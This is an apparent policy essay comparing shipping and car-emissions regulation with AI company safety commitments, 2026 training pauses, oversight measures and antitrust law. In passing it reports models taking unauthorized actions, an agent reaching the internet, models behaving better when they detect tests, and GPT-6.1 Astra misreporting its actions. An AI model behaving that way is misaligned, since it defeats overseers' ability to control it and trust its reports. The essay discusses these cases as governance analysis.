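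The IMO met again in London from 30 November to 4 December 2026 and did not hold the vote. Members agreed instead on the outline of a new text, which they will negotiate in April 2027 (Gao, 2026, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*). The rules would take effect in 2029, and ships would first have to comply in 2030. Secretary-General Arsenio Dominguez defended the decision not to vote, arguing that a divisive vote would make it harder for members to write guidelines and set up certification, which they still have to do. His argument is reasonable, since any member that lost the vote would still have to help enforce the result. States that register more than half the world's tonnage can also overturn an adopted rule by objecting in writing, according to The Maritime Executive.

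The new outline is weaker. According to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026), it starts with a single target, which would split into two at an unspecified date. A company that missed its target could invest in projects to clean up shipping instead of paying into the fund. It might earn a return on those investments, and so profit from missing the target. Tonga warned that the text only delays the main disputes until the next session.

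Most members supported the framework's basic design, according to the World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026), and much of the industry wanted a deal. The International Chamber of Shipping, which represents shipowners, said companies needed certainty before they could invest billions in ships that run on green fuels. cash.ch's *Kein verschärftes Klimaschutz-Regelwerk für die Schifffahrt* reports that German shipowners complain of facing stricter rules than their competitors, because the EU and Britain already have similar rules. A European charge helped bring about a global aviation agreement within four years, but a European charge has not been enough in shipping, partly because the United States was willing to threaten governments that supported the framework.

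The United States proposes voluntary rewards for using cleaner fuels instead of a compulsory carbon price, according to MarineLink's *IMO Talks End Without Decision on Shipping Carbon Price*. Shipping has made some progress without the framework. In 2025 its carbon intensity, which measures emissions relative to the transport work ships could do, was 33.1 percent lower than in 2008. However, the IMO's existing efficiency rules are binding, and sailing more slowly also saves money. The switch to cleaner fuels, which costs more, has barely started, with biofuels making up only 1.2 percent of reported fuel use.

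### Oil discharges and tanker equipment

The IMO's older rules on oil pollution had much better results, at least where they required shipowners to install specific equipment. Until the 1950s, tankers washed out their empty tanks with seawater and dumped the oily mixture at sea. An average tanker lost about 400 tons of oil per voyage, and the whole fleet dumped a million tons or more a year. *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean* (Mitchell 1995) compares the two kinds of rule that governments tried.

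| | Limits on discharge | Required equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | No more than 60 litres of oil per mile, and 1/15,000 of cargo capacity per voyage; no visible oil within 50 miles of land | Separate tanks for ballast water, and systems that wash tanks with crude oil |
| How inspectors could check | Aircraft and naval patrols at sea; tank inspections in oil-exporting countries | Inspection during construction or in any port |
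| Who could punish a breach | Often only the country where the ship was registered | The country that found it, which could also detain the ship |
| What it did to costs | Careful procedures could save $17,000 a voyage | Separate ballast tanks cost $5 million per ship, plus $1,500 a voyage |
| Industry's view | Preferred | Opposed by most shipping states |

Mitchell (1994), in *Regime design matters*, found much higher compliance by owners with the equipment rules than by captains with the discharge limits, although one would expect the opposite on cost alone. Both kinds of rule applied to the same countries in the same period and gave companies strong economic reasons to cheat, so he attributed the difference to how governments had designed the rules.

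Captains broke the discharge limit at night or far from land, where patrols were unlikely to see them. An average voyage lost 400 tons, about 60 times what the limit allowed, but it was difficult to prove which ship had left a slick. Even when there was proof, the case often went to the country where the ship was registered, which had little reason to punish an owner who paid to register there. A missing ballast tank, by contrast, was visible in every port for the life of the ship. Detention was also a serious penalty, because a tanker earns nothing while it waits.

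The equipment rules also cost governments little to enforce, because shipyards, insurers and the classification societies that certify ships already inspected vessels and could check for the tanks with little extra work. An owner who wanted to cheat would have had to persuade a shipyard to build an illegal ship and a society to certify it. Mitchell concluded that the equipment rules prevented violations, whereas the discharge rules mostly tried to deter them. Shipowners had accepted the tanks largely to avoid an American proposal for double hulls, which would have cost even more.

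### What carries over to AI

The 1998 promise failed even though everyone agreed to measure emissions in grams per kilometre. Without that unit, nobody could have shown that ACEA was 12 grams short, set the limit for each company or calculated a fine. AI developers have no equivalent. Lawmakers could fine a developer each time an agent escaped its test environment, but they could not tell what number of escapes was safe.

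A shared unit would not be enough either, because test results can differ from behaviour in ordinary use, as they did with cars. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million of its diesel cars had software that could recognise an official test and reduce nitrogen oxide emissions during it. Some AI models can also detect tests and behave better during them, even if no engineer intended this. Inspectors would therefore need records of what models do in ordinary use, much as the EU now collects fuel data from cars on the road.

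Averages and offsets suit carbon dioxide because a tonne does the same damage whoever emits it. A small Fiat's low emissions could make up for a Porsche's high ones under ACEA's collective target, and an airline can offset its emissions by paying for cleaner cooking stoves in another country. They do not suit AI risk, because four careful developers cannot make up for a fifth whose agents take over other companies' servers, and paying for safety research elsewhere would not contain a developer's own model. Each AI developer would need its own limit, as carmakers had after 2009.

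Mitchell's findings are the most useful for AI, because equipment rules do not depend on measuring harm. Regulators could require a sealed test environment, logs the company cannot alter and a working emergency shutdown, all of which an inspector can check before training begins. A rule that an agent must not cause serious harm is more like the limit on discharges, because inspectors may learn of a violation only after the damage, if at all.

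The comparison between tankers and AI has limits. Monitoring software is easier to disable than a ballast tank, which is part of the hull, and a company could switch it off the day after an inspection. Tankers also had to visit ports that their owners did not control, while Google runs its models in its own data centres. Inspectors would therefore need continuing access, or controls built into the chips. Smaller developers that rent computing power are more like tanker owners, because a cloud company could refuse to run their models without the required equipment.

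Carmakers made their promise in 1998, and the law that replaced it did not apply to their whole fleets until 2015. The 17-year delay led to extra carbon dioxide emissions, some of which stricter targets could later make up for. If an AI company fails to contain a dangerous model, a law that takes effect years later cannot undo the harm.

CORSIA's rule on routes would be easier to copy. A government could apply the same safety requirements to every model sold in its territory, wherever the developer is based, so local developers would not lose customers at home by complying. The EU's AI Act already covers foreign companies that sell models in Europe. But opposition from China and the United States forced the EU to retreat in aviation, and the United States has twice helped stop a shipping agreement that most countries supported. Most of the leading AI developers are American, so a European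 rule that slowed them down would probably meet even stronger resistance.

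## Whether AI companies keep promises that nobody enforces

European carmakers promised to meet a numerical target, which anyone could check, but missed it. AI companies have made safety promises since 2023, but few contain numbers, so researchers first had to decide what would count as keeping them.

### The 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023, seven companies made eight commitments to the Biden White House, including promises to share safety practices, test models for dangerous abilities, protect model weights from theft and reward outsiders who report flaws. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

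In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the original wording. They searched what the 16 companies had published about themselves up to the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored every company on every question. They agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

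The average company satisfied 53 percent of the questions. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, ahead of Anthropic (80), Google (77) and Microsoft (73). Amazon and Meta each got 67 percent, and Apple came last with 13.

| What the companies promised | Average score |
|---|---|
| Join a forum for sharing information | 100% |
| Label AI-made audio and images | 92% |
| Share information with other companies | 56% |
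| Belong to a forum that shares information on risks | 44% |
| Reward outsiders for reporting flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 17% |
| Share non-public information with the government | 13% |

The four questions on information sharing average 53 percent, the same as the overall score. If sharing needed little enforcement, companies would probably have done better on it than on the rest. They all joined a forum, since all belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, but Wang and colleagues could not confirm that its members exchanged information on risks there. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements that gave the government direct access to their models. The record has probably improved since, because the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed their information-sharing agreement in March 2025.

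Wang and colleagues also give the average score for protecting weights as 22.9 percent, but it cannot be more than 21 percent, because eleven companies scored zero and none scored above two-thirds. A low score does not necessarily mean poor security, since a company that guards its weights well but publishes nothing about it gets zero. Publishing too much would also help thieves. Still, every question on weights was satisfied by at least one company, so the others could presumably have disclosed something.

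Some of the high scores are just as hard to interpret. Half the companies got full marks for labelling without doing anything, because they did not make audio or image models. Every company reported what its models could do, something it also does to advertise them. Meta got credit for protecting children because it worked with child-safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms makes some abuse impossible to detect.

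The study cannot show what the companies would have done without the commitments. Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74 percent and the others 41 percent, but the members are also among the richest companies on the list and have the most staff to write safety documents.

### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 organisations signed a more demanding pledge, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The framework had to define what level of risk the company would consider intolerable and explain how the company would stay below that level. Each company also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not reduce the risk enough.

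On paper, this promise goes much further than the 2023 commitments. But it is hard to break, because each company chooses its own threshold, decides whether its own model has crossed it, and may change its approach later as long as it publicly explains why.

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, includes a list of published frameworks from about late 2025. Ten of the 16 are on the list. The other six are IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and the Chinese company Zhipu. Some may not have been building models near the frontier, but all six had signed the promise to publish a framework.

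The pledge did not cause all ten to act. Anthropic had published its framework in September 2023 and OpenAI in December 2023, and Google DeepMind's came out in the same month as the summit. Imitation explains this sequence at least as well. Dario Amodei of Anthropic calls the process a "race to the top". He asks new hires who chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down why. He says other companies almost always take more interest in the practice after a few such messages. Zvi Mowshowitz of thezvi likes the mechanism but points out that it works well only if Anthropic stays near the front, which encourages everyone to race on capabilities too.

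Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a scorecard from a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published fuller versions of their frameworks. It concluded that the frameworks had "weak teeth", because some lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear decision-maker. The companies published the fuller versions as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the European Union, according to the index, so binding law deserves some of the credit.

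#### The Chinese pledge

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed AI safety commitments organised by a think tank under China's industry ministry. In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, Singer (2025) found the wording on transparency and testing for severe threats so close to that of the Seoul commitments that he thought they had directly inspired it. Zhipu signed both sets of commitments.

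Under the Chinese version, companies commit to more on data security and open-source models. They do not have to define risks they would refuse to take, so it has no equivalent of the promise to stop. The Chinese version may matter more than its wording suggests, because the industry alliance behind it also drew up a voluntary pledge in 2019 and 2020 that became a basis for Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

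### When a rival is less careful

The Seoul promise to stop has no exception for what other companies do, but the frameworks of the three leading American developers now take rivals into account, in different ways.

| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current version | April 2025 | April 2026 | July 2026 |
| If a rival's safeguards are weaker | May relax its own requirements | May judge that its own release adds little risk | Need not delay, unless it has a clear lead |
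| Limits on this | Must confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment and stay more protective than the rival | For releases, applies only to misuse by people | May still choose to pause |

OpenAI added its clause in April 2025. Under *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company must also find that relaxing its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out the clause at the time. One strength of the clause is that outsiders should learn when OpenAI uses it.

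Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reasons that releasing a model adds little danger if similar models are already available with few safeguards. This is sensible for misuse, since a criminal who wants help with a pathogen will pick whichever model is easiest to trick. It would be a poor argument about agents that escape, because each company's agents can escape separately and the risks add up. The framework does not apply the argument to releases of models that might pursue their own aims. But for protecting weights against theft, it lets Google compare its security with that of similar models for both misuse and models that might pursue their own aims. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, in the newsletter frontierrisk, considered the update an improvement overall but criticised its reliance on internal judgment, with little accountability to outsiders.

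#### How Anthropic's promise changed

Anthropic has changed its position the most. Its 2023 policy committed it to pause development if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next danger level. Anthropic removed this commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI governance research centre. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic no longer promises to take the industry-wide measures on its own.

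Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains why the company dropped its promise to pause dangerous AI development. If a careful company stopped while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

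The policy also acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen". Anthropic therefore gave up the promise before anything had tested it. People disagree about whether the promise was ever unconditional. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal commentary published with the change, noted that earlier versions of the policy had always warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. A commenter on the post replied that Anthropic employees had never described the policy that way in conversation, and that Anthropic could simply have said the promise was conditional. Both can be right, because many people will remember the main promise and overlook a warning that it may change.

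Anthropic had already changed another promise around the time it became relevant. In 2023 it committed to define its fourth level of safeguards before any model reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level safeguards without having written the detailed warning tests for the fourth. When Obsolete raised this in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to a revision from October 2024. In the month of the release, Anthropic also narrowed the third level so that its security standard no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. The company argued that few employees could steal one and that the main danger came from users getting past the safeguards. This argument is reasonable, but it would have been more persuasive if the company had made it a year earlier.

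Conditional promises have advantages. In Han and colleagues' models, careful companies do better if they refuse to hold back for rivals that will not promise the same. Anthropic also promises that if all its competitors can show they have catastrophic risk under control, it will match them and delay its own models until it does. If it is clearly ahead, it promises to wait until it can show its model is safe or until it loses its lead.

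But neither condition covers a close race in which one company is careless, the case most people worry about. Suppose xAI or a Chinese developer released a model that could help people make biological weapons, with hardly any safeguards. OpenAI could relax its requirements, Google could judge that its own release added little, and Anthropic would have no duty to delay. All three could become less careful without breaking a promise.

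### The pauses of 2026

The companies behaved better in 2026 than one might expect from these clauses. OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped valuable work several times without a law requiring it.

| When | Company | What it held back | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer, several weeks | Anthropic | Training of unreleased models | Two incidents, one of them involving Mythos 5 |
| August, two weeks | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | The Hugging Face attack, and signs that its new Astra model might be a critical hacking risk |
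| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | An agent in training had reached the internet |
| 28 September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results on alignment tests |
| November to January, at least six weeks | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | No incident, according to Amodei |

Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks.

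These pauses were expensive. OpenAI said in August that its new security standards had caused significant costs and delays, and that extra monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing power needed for the activity it covered. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold after the two weeks ended, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). During its summer pause, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and stopped developing new features. The teams could return to their old jobs only after meeting set security criteria, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

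OpenAI's August pause comes closest to showing that a company kept a written promise. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards for a model with critical capabilities during development, not just at release, and OpenAI tightened its controls when it thought Astra might be such a model. But the Hugging Face attack had also brought a lawsuit and a lot of bad publicity, which would have given any company a reason to pause.

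In September, OpenAI fixed the gap in its network and also abandoned training of the model involved, even though the training had correctly penalised the behaviour, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*. Customers would never have seen the unfinished model, so the decision was not mainly about pleasing them.

OpenAI's cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra is weaker evidence. In tests, the model was not always honest about what it had done and sometimes acted without asking permission, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Sam Altman called the decision part of the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. GPT-6 Astra was also less than a month old, so OpenAI still had a new model to sell.

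#### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November, Anthropic said it would delay pretraining its next model from November to January. It also paused general releases of new frontier models and will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for AI research. Scripps News reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company is moving technical staff to safety work and setting up computers that better protect model weights.

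Amodei called the delay substantial, because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's share price rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, eleven days after the company first sold shares to the public, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Other news may have moved the price, but investors evidently did not think Anthropic would lose its position because of the delay.

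The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, about 6 percent of its length. This is probably largely because pretraining is just one stage of AI development and Anthropic's smaller research projects are continuing.

The estimate counts only the time the world gains, not the value of moving engineers to security for six weeks, which could be larger. In Gan's scenario, a lab cut its risk by a third by spending more on safety, even though every capability arrived on its original date. Although the delay is therefore good evidence that Anthropic will make some sacrifice, it is poor evidence that companies acting alone can slow the field.

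METR, which Anthropic invited to study its internal data and interview staff, estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, Anthropic can recover the progress lost in six weeks sooner than before.

### What outsiders can check

Outsiders learned about most of these pauses from the companies themselves, sometimes late. On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic said its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. By 1 September, Anthropic had disclosed its own pause of several weeks. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) traced that pause to incidents the company had reported in late July.

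The companies also have limited knowledge of one another's safety practices. OpenAI said its pause hurt it competitively and that it had to decide without knowing whether other labs applied comparable standards, according to the Greek news site InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Anthropic likewise admits that it will often lack the information to know whether its policy's conditions about competitors apply.

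#### Embedded evaluators

Amodei promised in September to admit embedded evaluators, and OpenAI later made the same promise. An evaluator with an employee's access could read internal messages, watch a training run and ask an engineer why an alarm was switched off. Amodei says Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators.

Mowshowitz says the access has fallen short of the promise. He thinks letting evaluators in is useful, but that the companies have not shown them everything an employee would see, because they have trade secrets to protect and full access is expensive and inconvenient. Neither company has an obvious way to prove him wrong without publishing what its evaluators asked for and what it refused.

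METR's work at Anthropic shows why even partial access is valuable. Outsiders could not have estimated how quickly the company's internal models were improving, because many were not on sale. The finding is also more credible because it was awkward for a company calling for a slowdown.

Anthropic's policy also lets an external reviewer of its risk reports publish criticisms, including complaints about how Anthropic handled the review, as long as the reviewer doesn't reveal trade secrets. The trust that helps oversee the company can request a review and must approve the reviewer. At least 200 employees see each report unredacted, which makes a false statement harder to hide. These are fairly strong rules for a voluntary policy, though Anthropic can change them whenever its board agrees.

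#### Audits and computing power

Anthropic's yearly compliance review, like the first audits in Google's plan, covers procedures rather than results. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now writes safety cases, structured arguments that a model is safe enough for the next stage, but internal bodies and a committee of its foundation's board oversee them. An auditor could confirm that a safety case exists and that someone signed it, but judging whether its argument is right takes the skills of a frontier researcher.

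Some promises are easy to audit. OpenAI's August rules require staff to pause a suspicious activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert is false. Anyone with access to the logs could count how often staff followed this rule.

Computing power is harder to hide than a document. A company with 100,000 chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would take about 29 days to reach 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the FRONTIER Act. An inspector who knew how many chips the company used, and for how long, could confirm that it had not completed a run of that size during a pause. The inspector would need records of every job in every data centre, because the same chips might be used to answer customers' questions.

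Monitoring computing power would miss much of the progress in AI. Anthropic's policy gives the example of a year in which developers train with three times as much computing power and their methods become three times as efficient. The effective scale of training grows ninefold, but monitoring would record only the threefold increase in computing power. It also would not measure whether a model is honest or its safeguards work.

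OpenAI has suggested measuring capabilities directly, partly with perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that laboratories' scores are hard to compare and that perplexity does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI published its own scores over time, but they come from its private code, so outsiders cannot reproduce them.

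### What the next year could show

Anthropic's delay is due to end in January 2027, and Amodei has said the company will extend it if he is not satisfied with its safety progress. If training resumes on schedule, outsiders will learn little unless Anthropic publishes what it had to achieve first, such as criteria like those its engineers had to meet in the summer. Extending the delay after OpenAI had released a stronger model would be much better evidence that a company can keep a promise when doing so harms its own interests.

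OpenAI is rewriting its Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from 2023. In September, it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. If the new framework makes that a firm condition and removes or tightens the clause on rivals, OpenAI will have bound itself more strictly after a bad year. If OpenAI instead loosens the clause shortly before it has a model that would otherwise have failed, it will repeat the pattern of Anthropic's revisions.

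A company sometimes has good reason to make such changes when it learns something new, and some changes will make a rule stricter. But if most of them loosen a rule within a few months of when it starts to matter, the promises are not restraining anyone. Researchers could already check this in the public version histories of all three frameworks.

Embedded evaluators could provide evidence of whether companies keep their promises by publishing how much access they received. It would also be evidence if they published a finding that embarrassed their host company and kept their positions. If an evaluator left without explanation or had to submit every criticism for approval, that would count against the arrangement. By January it should also be clear whether the signatories of the White House accord have hired the auditors they agreed to hire.

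The hardest test would be a careless release by a competitor, because all three companies' written commitments leave them some freedom in that case. If they kept their safeguards anyway, or if OpenAI announced an adjustment and met its own conditions, the sceptics would have to reconsider. In September, Mowshowitz suggested a friendlier test when he urged Anthropic to respond to the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra by holding back its own strongest models until the end of the year. Anthropic kept updating Mythos and Fable and did not pause general releases until two months later, so it is hard to say whether the cancellation encouraged the pause.

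Researchers could also repeat the scoring by Wang and colleagues with evidence from 2026, separating the promises that law now covers from those it does not. Companies may treat the two differently, which would complicate the comparison. Anthropic writes one document to comply with SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, and keeps a separate voluntary policy, which Mowshowitz considers the real one. If he is right, a legal duty to publish a framework may produce a more cautious text without changing what the company does, and researchers would learn more from the incidents, the logs and the length of the pauses than from the text.

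## Whether competition law lets rivals bind one another

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have each kept some freedom to relax their safeguards if a rival is careless. They could give up that freedom by contract, so that a company that broke its promise would owe the others money. But competition law (antitrust law in the United States) restricts what rivals may agree with one another. A court could refuse to enforce the contract and order the companies to pay damages for signing it. The legal risk depends mostly on whether they agree to share tests, meet a common standard or slow down.

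### The Sherman Act's two tests

Section 1 of the Sherman Act (1890) prohibits contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Almost every contract restrains somebody's trade, so the Supreme Court reads the section as banning only unreasonable restraints. Courts use two tests to decide which restraints are unreasonable, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's analysis of AI pacing agreements.

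Some agreements among rivals are automatically illegal, or illegal "per se", including agreements to fix prices, rig bids, divide up customers or limit output that are not part of a real joint project. Courts do not consider the motives for these agreements or their results. In 1990 the Supreme Court applied this rule to lawyers in Washington, DC, who had refused new cases for poor defendants until the city raised their fees. It ruled against the lawyers even though it was willing to assume that the old fees were too low and that the higher ones had brought defendants better lawyers.

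Courts judge most other cooperation under the "rule of reason", which weighs benefits against harms. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement seriously damages competition. The companies can answer that it also helps competition, perhaps by creating a better product, and the plaintiff can reply that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit. Most plaintiffs fail at the first step, so the choice of test often decides the case.

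A restriction that would be illegal by itself can be judged under the rule of reason if a legitimate joint project needs it. For example, Mondaq's *Collaborations In The Chemicals Industry* argues that companies developing a product together may sometimes have to agree on prices.

Violating Section 1 of the Sherman Act is a crime, with fines of up to $100 million for a company and up to ten years in prison for an executive. Customers can also sue for three times what they lost, and each company in the agreement is liable for the whole sum. If 10 million subscribers had each overpaid by $1 a month for a year, damages would be $360 million, and any one of the companies might have to pay all of it.

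### The engineers' safety defence

The National Society of Professional Engineers once barred its members from quoting a price until a client had chosen an engineer. When the Justice Department sued, the society argued that competing on price would push engineers into cheap, hasty work and make buildings and bridges less safe. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled against the society without deciding whether that was true. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that the rule of reason does not support "a defense based on the assumption that competition itself is unreasonable", so an industry that wants an exception has to ask Congress.

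The case for pacing is uncomfortably similar to the engineers' argument that competition would make them careless. Dario Amodei of Anthropic argues that competition makes developers build faster than is safe.

AI companies could argue that their case is different because the engineers' ban covered simple jobs as well as dangerous ones, whereas a limit on AI could apply only to models with dangerous abilities. The Court also accepted that some professional rules make competition work better. Developers might argue that customers cannot see some flaws in an agent, so a common limit would let companies compete on quality without hiding risks. Justice Harry Blackmun, joined by William Rehnquist, agreed that the engineers' ban was illegal but worried that the Court's reasoning might also condemn beneficial rules.

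The argument about quality covers only benefits to customers. But the main benefit of pacing would be avoiding a disaster that could hurt people who never bought the product, and a court might refuse to count that benefit. One of the unnamed competition experts surveyed for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) doubted that *Professional Engineers* lets courts weigh lost competition against benefits of another kind.

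### Sharing tests, setting standards and slowing down

If OpenAI gives Google a tool for detecting jailbreaks, each company can still decide for itself what to build and when to sell it, so a court would almost certainly apply the rule of reason, and the companies would probably win. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Their statement covered technical material such as the signatures of known attacks, not prices, output or business plans.

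Companies that share safety information can run into trouble with competition law if they also share commercial plans. If OpenAI told Google that its next model would not be ready until March, Google could relax its own schedule. The Frontier Model Forum's exchange of information about "capabilities of concern" carries more of this risk than its exchange of jailbreaks. An outside evaluator who worked at two companies and carried release plans between them could create the same problem, even if the companies never spoke to each other.

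Courts usually also apply the rule of reason to common standards, because standards can help customers compare products. But rivals can misuse them, as two cases about safety standards show.

Steel companies feared competition from plastic tubing for electrical wires. In 1980 they recruited 230 people to join a fire safety association and vote against approving the tubing, which they said was a fire hazard. They won by 394 votes to 390. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court upheld a verdict for a maker of the plastic tubing.

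In the other case, *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a gas industry association refused its seal of approval to a company's burner, and gas suppliers then allegedly refused to supply gas for it. The Court let the company sue, even though the association said it tested for safety. A rejected developer could make a similar claim if cloud companies agreed among themselves not to run any model without a certificate from SAFA, the standards body that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are planning. Courts condemn such boycotts less readily today, but the claim would be stronger if a competitor had helped write the test.

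**An agreement to slow down** is the riskiest kind, because a court could treat it as a plain limit on output. A promise by five developers to train no model above a certain size before 2028 would probably be automatically illegal. Holland & Knight contrasts a joint promise to slow down with a joint investment in safety research that leaves each company to set its own timetable. A court would view the investment more favorably.

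Amodei's second step could include a rule that falls between the two, in which developers agree that a model able to break into computers on its own must pass certain alignment tests before anyone trains it further. This looks more like a quality standard, since a company whose model passed could continue at full speed. If the developers also ran the tests together, they could argue that a 30-day wait was a necessary part of a joint project. No US court has ruled on such an agreement between AI companies.

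### How carmakers broke the rules by sharing

Some supporters of technology sharing treat it as the option without legal risk. Two cases about car pollution show otherwise.

In 1955 the big American carmakers agreed to share their patents on pollution controls free of charge, officially to spread the technology quickly. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, alleging that the companies had also agreed not to compete in developing or installing the equipment. For instance, they had allegedly agreed not to fit a device for capturing engine fumes to cars sold outside California until the 1963 models, although they could have done so a year earlier.

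The government also alleged that the carmakers agreed in 1964 to tell California that they could not control exhaust fumes before the 1967 models. Independent companies then produced devices that worked, and the carmakers had to fit controls to their 1966 models. The carmakers settled in the autumn of 1969 without admitting guilt. They promised not to hold back one another's research, and to license the shared patents free to anyone who asked.

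The sharing itself weakened carmakers' incentive to invent, because a company that had to give every rival a better device for free gained little by developing it first. AI developers could face the same problem if they had to share every alignment method immediately, although a method that also made their own models safer or more useful would still be worth developing.

In July 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million in total. They had met with Daimler for years to discuss cleaning diesel exhaust with AdBlue, a liquid that breaks down nitrogen oxides. The three companies agreed on AdBlue tank sizes and on how far a car should travel between refills. Each then knew that the others would not clean exhaust more thoroughly than the law required, although all three had the technology to do so. Daimler escaped a fine because it had reported the cartel.

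The Commission objected to only some of the companies' cooperation. It accepted their common design for the opening through which drivers refill the tank, and their joint work on software for dosing the liquid. The companies could share technology as long as they still competed over how well it cleaned the exhaust.

Both groups of carmakers agreed, or allegedly agreed, to do less for the public, while AI companies say they want to do more, so the cases do not imply that safety pacts are generally unlawful. They are a good reason to write such a pact so that it sets only a minimum. If three developers agreed to test every model for 30 days, a lawyer should make sure that each remained free to test for 60 days and advertise it.

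Sharing information about distillation (training a model on a rival's outputs) carries a smaller risk. In April 2026 Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, declined to judge such sharing but said the division monitored this kind of work, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). Telling a rival how a distillation attack works is close to ordinary threat sharing. An agreement among developers to cut off a customer suspected of it would look more like a boycott.

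### The lawsuit over the slowdown

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei called for a slowdown, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in northern California. They pay for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok, and want to represent subscribers across the country. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they allege that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than they would have under competition. They want triple damages and a court order to stop the alleged conduct (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*).

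The complaint relies on public statements, not leaked emails or secret witnesses. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the replies of Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis as acceptance. Amodei had written that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", and Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs say this shows that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead.

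The plaintiffs argue that rivals may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. This argument is very close to the rule in *Professional Engineers*. The plaintiffs do not allege that the safety worries are fake. They accept that the companies may ask Congress or the White House for AI rules, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

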